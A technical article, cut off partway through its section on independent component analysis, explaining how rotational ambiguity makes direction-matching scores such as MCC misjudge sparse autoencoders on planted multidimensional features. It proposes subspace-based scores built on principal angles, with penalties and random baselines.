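# Rotational ambiguity in multidimensional features, and how it misleads scores against planted ground truth

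## Planted features, directions and subspaces

Rotational ambiguity arises when the data determine which plane, or higher-dimensional flat space, a set of points occupies but not which axes to use within it. It affects interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained neural network represents internally. Researchers often test an interpretability method on artificial data in which they have planted known features, then score the method by how closely each direction it returns lines up with a planted direction. If the planted features include a plane whose axes were chosen arbitrarily, a method can find the plane exactly and still score poorly.

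### Activations as sums of features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network holds an activation for each token, which is a vector of several hundred numbers in small models and several thousand in large ones. The individual numbers, or neurons, are a poor guide to what the model represents. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

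The usual remedy is to think of the activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, and to look for meaningful directions there, which may cut across all the neurons at once. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of a news headline, "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". A good representation of that headline should carry the facts that it is about tennis, that it mentions Djokovic, that the event took place in England, that the win was decisive, and so on. Each such property is a feature. If feature number i has direction aᵢ and is present to the degree zᵢ, the activation x is a weighted sum:

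x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

There are far more possible features than dimensions, so M is very large, but any one headline involves only a few features, so nearly all the z's are zero. With more directions than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and each feature interferes slightly with others. This crowding is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks and found that superposition appeared once the features were sparse, meaning rarely active.

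A method has to find the directions from the activations alone. The most widely used method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called atoms, from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation into a list of coefficients, one per atom, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each atom by its coefficient and adds up the results. Training adjusts both so that the sum uses few atoms and comes as close as possible to the original activation.

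Sparsity chooses between codes that reconstruct an activation equally well. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the dictionary has three atoms: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). For the activation x = (1.2, 1.6), an encoder that takes the dot product of x with each atom gets 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. If it keeps only the largest coefficient and sets the rest to zero, the code is (0, 0, 2), and the decoder returns x exactly, since 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The first two atoms could also reconstruct x exactly, with coefficients 1.2 and 1.6, but that code uses two atoms instead of one. Other SAEs don't fix the number of atoms and instead penalize the sum of the coefficients. That sum is 2.0 for the one-atom code and 2.8 for the two-atom code, so the penalty also favors the one-atom code.

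On real models, the results can be easy to interpret. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 atoms on a layer of 512 neurons, and one atom responded to Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the atom was active. When they removed the atom's contribution, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse. They could check this atom so closely because Arabic script has an independent definition (a range of character codes). Most atoms have no such definition to check against, and they concede that they picked their showcase features partly because those features do.

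### Why researchers plant features

No one has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers sometimes generate synthetic activations instead. The researcher chooses a set of directions, decides at random which are active in each sample and how strongly, and adds them up. These directions are called planted features, and they are known because the researcher chose them. Elhage and colleagues built their synthetic inputs for this reason, and Bricken and colleagues call toy models with a known answer "crucial to our early progress".

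These data sets have since become large. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants 16,384 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, with about 34 active in a typical sample. It also includes some complications that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect in real models. Some features tend to occur together, some are much more frequent than others, and some can occur only when a broader "parent" feature does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The usual score for a dictionary is the cosine matching score, which pairs planted directions with recovered ones and averages the cosines of the angles within each pair.

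Researchers need planted features because an SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the features behind them, and reconstruction figures alone don't reveal this failure. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, some of them much more frequent than others, and gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active atoms. All four reconstructed about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the planted features, almost all of them the most frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all the features were equally frequent, the fourth SAE recovered 99.9%, while one of the other three came close to only 3 of the 3,200 and still reconstructed about two thirds of the variance.

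Researchers also use planted data to check other scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) takes several scores used on real language models and tests whether they rise and fall with true quality, which can be computed only on synthetic data. A flaw in the recovery score would therefore distort both the ranking of SAEs and the judgment of other scores, including those that researchers use on real models, where the true features are unknown.

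### From one direction to several

All the planted features so far have been single directions. That choice reflects the linear representation hypothesis. In the form Elhage and colleagues popularised, the hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found that 612 papers had used the term by the end of 2025, often as a working assumption rather than a claim to test. They distinguish a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

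A circle needs two dimensions, but much of the linear picture still applies to it. Chris Olah made this point in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He wrote that the original wording had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly, meaning that features add up and a stronger feature is a longer vector. He thought the second claim was much more important, and it allows features with several dimensions.

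Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, wrote the extended hypothesis down. In the notation of Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, and leaving out a noise term, it is

x = V₁z₁ + V₂z₂ + … + V_F z_F

The formula looks almost the same as before, but each feature now has its own subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space through the origin. The columns of the matrix Vᵢ are an orthonormal basis for that subspace, meaning a set of perpendicular axes of unit length. zᵢ is now a short list of coordinates, one for each axis, instead of a single number. For a plane in a 768-dimensional space, Vᵢ has 768 rows and two columns, and zᵢ has two entries. As before, only a few features are active at once, and different features occupy nearly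 perpendicular subspaces. If every Vᵢ has just one column, the formula reduces to the one-direction version, which a standard SAE assumes.

### The same plane with other axes

When each feature has a single direction, the data determine those directions under suitable conditions. Peng and colleagues proved that if the features occur in rich enough combinations, any equally economical dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly must be the original, except perhaps for the order of its atoms. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask when two training runs will produce nearly the same dictionary, allowing for differences in the order and sign of the atoms. One of their conditions is that no two atoms always occur together.

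A feature that fills a plane breaks this condition. A typical point in the plane has non-zero coordinates on both axes, so both axes are in use whenever the feature is active. Peng and colleagues note the same limit in their theory, where two features that always occur together cannot be disentangled.

The algebra takes one line. An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix Q whose transpose undoes it, so that QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Multiplying by Q rotates a space, possibly with a mirror reflection, and leaves all lengths and angles as they were. (From here on, "rotation" covers reflections too.) For any such Q of the right size,

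V z = V(QQᵀ)z = (VQ)(Qᵀz)

The columns of VQ are a new set of perpendicular axes for the same subspace, and Qᵀz gives the coordinates of the same point along them. The activation is unchanged because (VQ)(Qᵀz) = Vz, so someone who sees only activations cannot tell whether they came from V and z or from VQ and Qᵀz.

For example, one surveyor maps a cabin 3 km east and 4 km north of a village, so z = (3, 4). A second surveyor maps the same area with the north arrow turned about 37 degrees to the west. In the first surveyor's coordinates, the new "east" axis is (0.8, 0.6) and the new "north" axis is (−0.6, 0.8). The cabin is now 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8 km along the new east and −0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 1.4 km along the new north. The two pairs of coordinates share no numbers, but the cabin hasn't moved, and both surveyors put it 5 km from the village. A hiker can use either map, as long as the coordinates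 and the north arrow come from the same one.

The amount of ambiguity depends on the feature's dimension. In one dimension, Q can only be 1 or −1, and the usual scores handle this by ignoring the sign of the cosine. In two dimensions, Q can be a rotation by any angle. In k dimensions, a rotation has k(k−1)/2 independent angles, which is three for a three-dimensional feature and six for a four-dimensional one. A score that compares directions one by one doesn't correct for any of these rotations.

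The theoretical appendix of *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) analyzes the effect of rotating the axes in a linear autoencoder, a simpler relative of the SAE. Reconstruction stays identical for every input. So does the output of any linear formula that uses all the coordinates, since weights a on the old coordinates give the same output as weights Qᵀa on the new ones. But a single coordinate read by itself can become less predictive. If a signal sits entirely in the first coordinate and the axes turn by 45 degrees, the signal spreads over both new coordinates, and each may predict less well than the old one did. This matters for SAEs because their users often read atoms one at a time.

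Conversely, a successful linear readout reveals little about which axes a network uses. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a linear formula predicted the latitude and longitude of Manhattan street intersections from a transformer's internal features. On intersections held out from the fitting, it reached an R² of 0.988 for both (1 would be perfect), against about 0.5 for an untrained network. This is strong evidence that the network holds a map, but it is not evidence that the network has a north axis, because anyone who can read off latitude and longitude can combine them to get position along any other pair of compass directions.

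Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, start from the same identity and argue that any penalty on a feature should depend only on the length of z, which no rotation changes. They treat the subspace, rather than any particular basis of it, as the unit of analysis. Olah left open whether a multidimensional feature might have a privileged basis, a set of one-dimensional features that is an especially natural way to describe it. A network's design can make some axes special. Elhage and colleagues point out that an operation that acts on each neuron separately makes the neuron axes special.

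A method that returns VQ instead of V is wrong only if the data can distinguish the two. Suppose the builder of a data set plants "tennis" and "England" on two perpendicular axes and lets each occur without the other. A method that returns axes halfway between them is wrong, because both of its atoms respond to a headline about English weather, and it could have found the planted axes from the samples with only one of the two features. Now suppose instead that the builder plants a circle, with every point on it equally likely, and uses a random number generator to pick the two perpendicular vectors that span its plane. Another run of the generator could have picked VQ, and the activations would have had exactly the same distribution. No method could tell from the data which pair the builder used, so a penalty for returning the other pair doesn't measure anything about the method.

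Location on a map can count as one feature or two, depending on how the places are distributed. Engels and colleagues mention latitude and longitude as a pair that may vary independently, in which case it is more natural to count two features. If places are scattered evenly over a round island, their distribution favors no axis, and north is only a convention. On a long, thin island like Manhattan, the distribution does favor an axis, but it runs along the island rather than due north.

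## A planted plane scored by directions and as a subspace

How much a method loses by returning VQ instead of V depends on the score. Most recovery scores, including the one in SynthSAEBench, compare single directions. That score works well there because every planted feature is a line. When the planted feature is a plane, a method that recovers it exactly can score anywhere from 0.707 to 1, depending on which axes it returns.

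### The score in SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start with random unit vectors for the 16,384 planted directions in SynthSAEBench, then push them apart a little. On average, a planted direction has an absolute cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbor, which is an angle of about 81 degrees. When a feature is on, it adds its direction multiplied by a positive number, typically 4 or 5, so all its values lie on a single line, on one side of the origin.

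Their version of the cosine matching score, called MCC, uses absolute cosines and one-to-one pairs:

MCC = (sum of |w_j · d_i| over the matched pairs) / min(L, N)

Here w_j is an atom, d_i is a planted direction, L is the number of atoms and N is the number of planted directions. MCC stands for mean correlation coefficient, although the formula averages cosines rather than correlations. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the largest total cosine, which may not be the pairing you get by matching the closest directions first. Suppose atom A has cosines of 0.7 and 0.6 with two planted directions, and atom B has cosines of 0.6 and 0.1 with them. Taking the largest cosine first gives pairs with cosines of 0.7 and 0.1, which total 0.8. The Hungarian algorithm gives pairs with cosines of 0.6 and 0.6, which total 1.2.

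The divisor also affects the MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 atoms, a quarter of the number of planted directions, because they expect SAEs on real language models to have fewer atoms than the model has features. An SAE of that size gets a perfect MCC if each atom coincides with a different planted direction, even though the other 12,288 directions are unmatched.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin used MCC to check other metrics on 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench (five designs at seven levels of sparsity). Sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier does with only a few atoms, generally rose with MCC. Spurious correlation removal measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears when certain atoms are deleted. With 500 atoms deleted, its rank correlation with MCC was −0.64, so SAEs with higher MCC tended to score worse. Chanin advises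 against using that metric, partly because of this result. The 35 SAEs had MCCs between 0.56 and 0.79, so an error of 0.1 in MCC would be large compared with the differences between them.

Scoring by direction is correct for planted lines, because the samples contain evidence about each direction and a rotated answer should score low. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with four planted directions. The learned encoder directions matched none of them and the decoder directions were rotated to compensate, yet the reconstruction loss, in the approximate form analyzed in the paper, was close to zero. The loss did not determine the axes, but the data did contain information about them because the planted features were sparse and separate.

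Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to extend SynthSAEBench to features that spread over curved surfaces, and they say that evaluating SAEs on such data "is challenging". Part of the difficulty arises even with a flat plane.

### Turning the axes of a planted plane

Take the evenly filled planted circle again, and call the two perpendicular unit vectors that span its plane v₁ and v₂. A method finds the plane exactly but returns axes turned by an angle t. There are two ways to pair two recovered axes with two planted ones. In one pairing, both absolute cosines are |cos t|. In the other, both are |sin t|. The matching keeps the better pairing, so

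score = max(|cos t|, |sin t|)

For two directions in a plane, the recovery score in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) is the larger of the mean absolute cosines for the two possible pairings.

The score is 1 when t is a multiple of 90 degrees, because such a rotation only swaps the axes or flips their signs. It is lowest at 45 degrees, where it drops to 0.707. If all angles are equally likely, the average score is, by symmetry, the average of cos t between 0 and 45 degrees, which is sin 45° ÷ (π/4) = 0.900. So a method that finds the plane perfectly but picks its axes at random loses a tenth of the score on average, and almost three tenths at worst.

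Many researchers also count a planted feature as recovered if its cosine with some atom exceeds a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.9, the turned basis passes if t is within 25.8 degrees of a multiple of 90 degrees, which happens for 25.8/45, or about 57%, of rotations. Both axes have the same cosine, so the plane always counts as either two successes or two failures.

Cut-offs are usually used with a slightly different score, the mean maximum cosine. It takes the cosine between each planted direction and the atom closest to it, then averages these cosines. Several directions can share the same atom. The score comes from an early SAE experiment, Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, in which Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun built a toy dataset with known features and found that a single-layer autoencoder with a sparsity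 penalty could recover them. *[Replication] Conjecture’s Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reports the score as "Mean Maximum Cosine Similarity (MMCS) with true features".

For an exact but turned basis of a plane, the mean maximum cosine equals the matching score, since each planted axis has a different closest atom (or a tie, at 45 degrees). The two scores can differ when atoms are missing. Suppose a dictionary has one atom halfway between v₁ and v₂ and another perpendicular to the plane, so it covers only one of the plane's two dimensions. The mean maximum cosine uses the halfway atom for both axes and gives 0.707, the same as for an exact basis turned by 45 degrees. One-to-one matching can use that atom only once and gives (0.707 + 0)/2 = 0.354.

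The choice of cut-off changes the verdict on a turned plane a great deal:

- Korznikov and colleagues use 0.8, which an exact basis would pass for 82% of rotations if signs are ignored. Their formula keeps the sign, which makes passing harder still.
- Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, derive the cut-off from the data. They take the smallest angle between any two planted features and allow an atom to stray by a third of it, so that no atom can count for two features. In a test with 256 features in 48 dimensions, the rule gave 0.946. About 42% of rotations would pass.
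- Tang and colleagues use 0.95, which about 40% would pass.

All three cut-offs come from experiments with planted lines, where they work as intended. For a planted plane, a stricter cut-off mostly tests whether the method's axes happened to match the planted ones.

### The worst case in d dimensions

The possible loss grows with the feature's dimension. For an exactly recovered subspace of dimension d, the matching score is always at least 1/√d, and in some dimensions it can equal 1/√d.

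Let q_ij be the entry in row i and column j of the rotation Q. It is the cosine of the angle between planted axis i and recovered axis j. The rows and columns of Q all have length 1, so the squares q_ij² sum to 1 along every row and every column. A matrix of non-negative numbers with this property is called doubly stochastic. Garrett Birkhoff proved that every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, each of which describes one way to pair the rows with the columns.

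Apply the theorem to the matrix of squares. It supplies a set of pairings, with weights that sum to 1, in which planted axis i meets recovered axis j with total weight q_ij². The total cosine of a pairing, averaged with those weights, is therefore the sum of q_ij² × |q_ij| over all i and j, or the sum of |q_ij|³. The best pairing is at least as good as this average:

d × score ≥ sum of |q_ij|³ over all i and j

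Now look at a single row. Its squares sum to 1, and under that condition the sum of its cubes is smallest when all d entries have the same size, 1/√d. The sum of the cubes is then d × (1/√d)³ = 1/√d. There are d rows, so the right-hand side is at least d/√d. Dividing by d gives

score ≥ 1/√d

The same bound holds for the mean maximum cosine, because in a row of d numbers whose squares sum to 1, the largest absolute value is at least 1/√d.

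A rotation reaches the bound only if all its entries have the same size. Dividing a Hadamard matrix (a square matrix of 1s and −1s with perpendicular rows) by √d gives such a rotation, with every entry equal to 1/√d or −1/√d. Every pairing then gets the same score, so the Hungarian algorithm cannot find a better one. In two dimensions, this rotation is the 45-degree turn (with a reflection), which scores 0.707. The worst score is 0.5 in four dimensions and 0.354 in eight.

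Hadamard matrices can exist only when d is 1, 2 or a multiple of 4. In three dimensions, the score therefore always stays above the bound of 0.577, but it can still be low. For the rotation matrix with 1/3 on the diagonal and −2/3 everywhere else, the best pairing scores 0.667.

A perfect answer for a four-dimensional feature can therefore score 0.5. All 35 trained SAEs in Chanin's audit scored higher than that on planted lines.

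### How the matching score gets rankings wrong

The deduction depends on the answer a method returns, and a worse answer can lose fewer points, so the deduction can distort a comparison between methods. A fixed deduction would do little harm, because it would lower every method's score by the same amount.

An exact basis of the planted plane, turned by 20 degrees within that plane, scores cos 20° = 0.940, although it can describe every point on the circle exactly. A pair that keeps v₁ but tilts v₂ by 20 degrees toward a direction outside the plane has cosines of 1 and 0.940, which average 0.970. This pair scores higher although it spans the wrong plane, and its best reconstruction of a point at v₂ misses 12% of the squared length.

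Extra atoms also raise the score. Suppose a dictionary has ten atoms in the plane, spaced 18 degrees apart over a half-turn. The score ignores signs, so a half-turn is enough. An SAE that allows only positive coefficients would also need the ten opposite atoms, and would get the same score. Every direction in the plane is then within 9 degrees of an atom or its opposite. The two planted axes are 90 degrees apart, which is five intervals, so they match different atoms equally well. The score is at least cos 9° = 0.988 wherever the planted axes are, and averages 0.996 over all orientations.

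An exact basis of two vectors can match the ten atoms' MCC of 0.988 only if it lies within 9 degrees of the planted axes, which is true of one rotation in five. The ten atoms therefore have a higher MCC than at least 80% of the exact bases, and a reader who looks only at MCC would prefer them. MCC does not penalize the eight unmatched atoms because it divides by the number of atoms or the number of planted features, whichever is smaller. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's second measure, feature uniqueness, would penalize them. It counts how many different planted features are the best match for some atom and divides by the number of atoms, which here gives 2/10.

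An SAE training objective that rewards sparsity can favor such a fan of atoms over an exact two-vector basis. For a random point on the circle, the nearest atom alone captures 99.2% of the squared length on average, while the exact basis almost always needs both vectors. The matching score also favors the fan.

Averaging over many features doesn't solve the problem. In a benchmark of thousands of planted circles, the random variation between rotations would average out. A method that returned every plane exactly, with random axes, would score very close to 0.900, and one that returned a fan of ten atoms for each plane would score close to 0.996. This gap would be stable and easy to reproduce, but it would not reflect any difference in how accurately the two methods had found the planes.

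### Scores that ignore the basis

The obvious fix is to compare the planes themselves. Statisticians have long needed such comparisons, and *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) introduces them with the same problem, which it calls "global rotational ambiguity". Let V be the matrix whose columns are the planted axes and W the matrix of recovered ones. The size of V − W (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is a poor measure of the distance between the planes, because it depends on which axes are used to describe each plane. If a plane is recovered exactly but with its axes turned by 45 degrees, the size of V − W is 1.08, although the two planes are identical.

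*Smoothness properties of principal angles between subspaces* (2023) describes geometry's standard way to remove the ambiguity, which is to treat two orthonormal bases P₁ and P₂ as the same object if P₁ = P₂Q for some rotation Q. Each such object is a subspace, and the set of all subspaces of a given dimension is called a Grassmannian. A good score for recovered subspaces compares two points of a Grassmannian. Several such scores exist, and almost all of them use principal angles.

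*The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification* (2015) defines the principal angles between two subspaces one at a time. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, but using only vectors perpendicular to the ones already chosen, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. Two planes have two principal angles, and the number of zeros among them is the dimension of the space the planes share. For instance, two walls that meet in a corner share the vertical line where they meet, so their first principal angle is 0. If the corner is square, the second is 90 degrees.

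The principal angles can be computed without a search. Their cosines are the singular values of VᵀW, the table of cosines between planted and recovered axes. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches space along certain perpendicular axes. If the recovered plane matches the planted one exactly, VᵀW is the rotation Q. A rotation preserves lengths, so both singular values are 1 and both angles are 0.

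If the method returns a plane with v₁ kept and v₂ tilted by 20 degrees, VᵀW has 1 and 0.940 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the angles between the planted and returned planes are 0 and 20 degrees. If it returns the same tilted plane with its axes turned by 45 degrees, the entries of VᵀW have absolute values 0.707, 0.707, 0.664 and 0.664. Every entry now looks like a poor match, and the matching score drops from 0.970 to 0.686, but the singular values are still 1 and 0.940, so the angles are unchanged.

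There are two convenient ways to turn the angles into a score between 0 and 1. Projector overlap is the average squared cosine:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_k) / k

The name comes from the projection matrix VVᵀ, which maps any point to the nearest point in the subspace. This matrix doesn't depend on the basis, since (VQ)(VQ)ᵀ = VQQᵀVᵀ = VVᵀ. Overlap is the average share of squared length that remains when a random direction in the planted subspace is projected onto the recovered one. For an isotropic feature, this equals the share of the feature's variance that the recovered subspace can capture, so it is closely related to the explained variance per planted factor that some benchmarks report. For an elongated feature, overlap differs from the share of variance because it weights errors along the short and long axes equally.

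The alternative is to rotate the recovered basis until it fits the planted one as well as possible, and then compare directions as before. Finding the best rotation is called the Procrustes problem. The solution again comes from the singular values, and the average cosine after the best rotation is

aligned cosine = (cos θ₁ + … + cos θ_k) / k

The matching score uses the Hungarian algorithm and absolute values to find the best fit among reorderings and sign flips of the axes. Procrustes alignment finds the best fit among all rotations, which include the reorderings and sign flips. So for planted and recovered bases of the same size, the aligned cosine is never lower than the matching score. For a single direction, the two are equal.

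Here are the examples so far, rescored:

| Recovered directions | Matching score | Principal angles | Overlap | Aligned cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted axes | 1.000 | 0°, 0° | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Exact plane, axes turned 20° | 0.940 | 0°, 0° | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Exact plane, axes turned 45° | 0.707 | 0°, 0° | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| One axis tilted 20° out of the plane | 0.970 | 0°, 20° | 0.942 | 0.970 |
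| The same tilted plane, axes turned 45° | 0.686 | 0°, 20° | 0.942 | 0.970 |
| Ten atoms in the plane | 0.988 or more | 0°, 0° | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| One atom halfway between the axes, one unrelated | 0.354 | 0°, 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Both subspace scores put every exact plane above the tilted one, whatever the axes.

The choice between the two is mostly a matter of preference. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* proves that the corresponding distances, one between projection matrices and one after the best rotation, always agree to within a factor of √2. For the tilted plane they are 0.484 and 0.347. The second comes from a formula listed in *Uncertainty quantification for complex systems with very high dimensional response* (2017), which is twice the square root of the sum of sin²(θ/2) over the principal angles θ. Other options include a block form of the Amari index from work on independent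 subspace analysis.

Distances that depend only on the largest principal angle are less suitable. *Asymmetric Metrics on the Full Grassmannian of Subspaces of Different Dimensions* (2022) warns against them where many small differences can matter more than one large one. They give the same value for a plane with one axis tilted by 20 degrees and a plane with both axes tilted by 20 degrees, whereas the overlap is 0.942 for the first and 0.883 for the second.

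The row for the ten atoms rests on an unstated assumption that the evaluator knows these atoms belong together. The evaluator can then replace them with two perpendicular vectors that span the same plane, and compute the angles from those. Some methods supply this grouping by returning their atoms in blocks, but a standard SAE returns a single long list. Letting the evaluator use the planted plane to choose the atoms is too generous, because a few thousand atoms in 768 dimensions normally span the entire space, so for any plane there is some set of atoms whose span contains it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses reconstruction error within a subspace, instead of matching directions, to determine whether a dictionary has captured it.

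### Where subspace scores are too generous

Suppose a builder plants two circles in perpendicular planes, and a method returns one four-dimensional block that contains both. Subspaces of dimensions k and k′ have min(k, k′) principal angles (*Random features for Grassmannian kernel approximation with bounded rank-one projections*, 2026), so the block has two with each plane, and all of them are zero. The overlap is therefore 1 for both planes, even though the method has not separated the two features and its block would be active whenever either occurred.

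One remedy is to match planted subspaces to recovered blocks one to one. The Hungarian algorithm can do this as before, using the overlap between a subspace and a block instead of the cosine between two directions. One plane is matched to the block and scores 1, the other is unmatched and scores 0, and the average is 0.5. This works only if the evaluator divides by the number of planted subspaces. The MCC rule divides by the smaller of the two counts, which is 1 here, and would make the score perfect again.

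Matching alone isn't enough, because a method could return the same four-dimensional block twice, and each plane would be matched to a different copy. In the extreme case, the block is the whole space. It contains every planted subspace, so its overlap with each is 1, and a method that returned enough copies of it would get a perfect score without learning anything.

A distance between subspaces of different dimensions can still give a perfect score to a recovered subspace that has too many dimensions. Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, extend the usual distance by measuring, in effect, how far the smaller subspace is from the nearest subspace of its own dimension inside the larger one. This definition is natural for many purposes, but the distance is zero whenever the larger subspace contains the smaller, so a recovery score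 needs an explicit penalty for the surplus dimensions.

The simplest penalty treats each surplus dimension as a principal angle of 90 degrees. The squared cosine of that angle is 0, so the sum in the overlap formula stays the same, but the evaluator divides it by the dimension of the larger subspace instead of by k. A four-dimensional block that contains a planted plane then scores 2/4 = 0.5, and an entire 768-dimensional space scores 2/768, or about 0.003.

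This penalty may be too strict when the extra dimensions have a legitimate cause. For example, the points of a circle in a plane that misses the origin span three dimensions, and a method that returns all three would score 0.667. Subtracting the feature's mean first avoids the problem. A milder penalty divides by the square root of k × k′, which gives 0.816 for the three-dimensional block and 0.707 for the four-dimensional one.

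Even a random subspace will also overlap with the planted one by chance. A random subspace of dimension k in a space of D dimensions favors no direction, so projecting a vector onto it preserves, on average, k/D of the vector's squared length. The expected overlap between a planted subspace and a random one of the same dimension is therefore k/D. For a plane in 768 dimensions this is 0.003, which is negligible. In a toy model with ten dimensions it is 0.2, and with five dimensions it is 0.4, so an overlap of 0.5 in five dimensions is barely better than chance.

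Subtracting k/D from the score and dividing by 1 − k/D sets the chance average for a single pair to 0 and keeps a perfect score at 1. But a matching algorithm picks the best pairs out of many, so its chance average is higher. For planted lines in 768 dimensions, the average squared cosine between two random directions is 1/768, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.036. The closest of 16,383 random directions to a given one has a cosine of about 0.15, according to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's calculation, so its squared cosine is about 17 times the average.

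It is therefore safer to simulate the baseline. The evaluator generates random blocks that match the method's in number and size, scores them with the same matching and penalties, and reports both results. Chen and colleagues do this for single directions when they plot the average best cosine of randomly initialized atoms. Random baselines have already weakened the case for other measures of SAE quality. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some of the SAEs' components at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted edits to the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

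Even with all three remedies, a subspace score is appropriate only for features that are subspaces. For separate lines such as "tennis" and "England", 0.707 is the correct matching score for axes halfway between them, and treating the two lines as one planted plane would wrongly raise it to 1. The evaluator should therefore score each planted feature at its own dimension. With the aligned cosine, a planted line then receives the same score as in MCC. If the method returns one two-dimensional block for both lines, the overlap rules above assign the block to one line with a score of 1/2 and give the other line 0, for an average of 0.25. This scoring requires the builder to know which planted features are lines and which are planes.

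## What independent subspace analysis can and cannot recover

A rotated basis is an error only if the data could have determined the axes. Signal processing researchers have worked out when this is possible for a related problem, in which several sensors record different mixtures of the same signals. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers signals that each lie along one direction. Independent subspace analysis (ISA) extends it to signals that fill a plane or a larger subspace, and its theory shows which rotations the data cannot rule out.

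### Independent component analysis

The standard illustration is a party where several people talk at once and several microphones each pick up a different blend of the voices. Let s be the list of the speakers' signals at one moment (the sources), and let x be the list of microphone readings. If there are as many microphones as speakers, and each reading is a weighted sum of the voices, then

x = A s

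Each column of the mixing matrix A is the direction of one source, so this is the earlier sum of features in different notation. The main difference is that A is square and invertible, so there is no superposition. ICA is given only the readings. It assumes that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the others, and it searches for directions that make the recovered sources independent.

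The sources' scale and order cannot be recovered from x, because doubling a source and halving its column leaves x unchanged, and so does listing the sources in another order. The usual convention removes the scale ambiguity by giving every source a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Most algorithms then whiten the data, which means changing coordinates linearly so that x has variance 1 in every direction. The covariance matrix of x is then the identity matrix I. It also equals AAᵀ, because the sources are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so AAᵀ = I and A is orthogonal. As Forré (2026) points out in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, this reduces the problem for k sources from k² unknown numbers to k(k−1)/2 angles, or from 100 to 45 for ten sources.

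Variances and correlations cannot determine those angles, because white data stay white after any rotation. Independence is a stronger requirement. For example, two independent sources that are each spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73 have a variance of 1, and their joint values fill a square. If the axes turn by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because when one is near its maximum of 2.45, the point is in a corner of the square and the other must be near 0. Only the original axes, apart from changes in their order and signs, make the coordinates independent.

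The joint density of two independent Gaussians with equal variance depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotation leaves it unchanged, and the coordinates along any pair of perpendicular axes are independent. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that if at most one source is Gaussian, the distribution of the whitened data determines A up to the order and signs of its columns. Forré gives a proof and also shows that the result fails with two Gaussian sources, because they can be rotated into each other without changing the distribution of x.

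### The fourth moment as a guide to the axes

An algorithm needs a quantity that it can compute for any direction and that peaks at the sources. Such a quantity is called a contrast, and a simple one uses the fourth moment, the average of the fourth power. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis for short from here on) is

kurt(y) = average of y⁴ − 3

The 3 makes the kurtosis of a Gaussian zero. Flat distributions, such as the uniform one, usually have negative kurtosis, and sources that are mostly zero with occasional large values have positive kurtosis. Now let y be a mixture w₁s₁ + … + w_k s_k of independent sources, with weights whose squares sum to 1. Then

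kurt(y) = w₁⁴ kurt(s₁) + … + w_k⁴ kurt(s_k)

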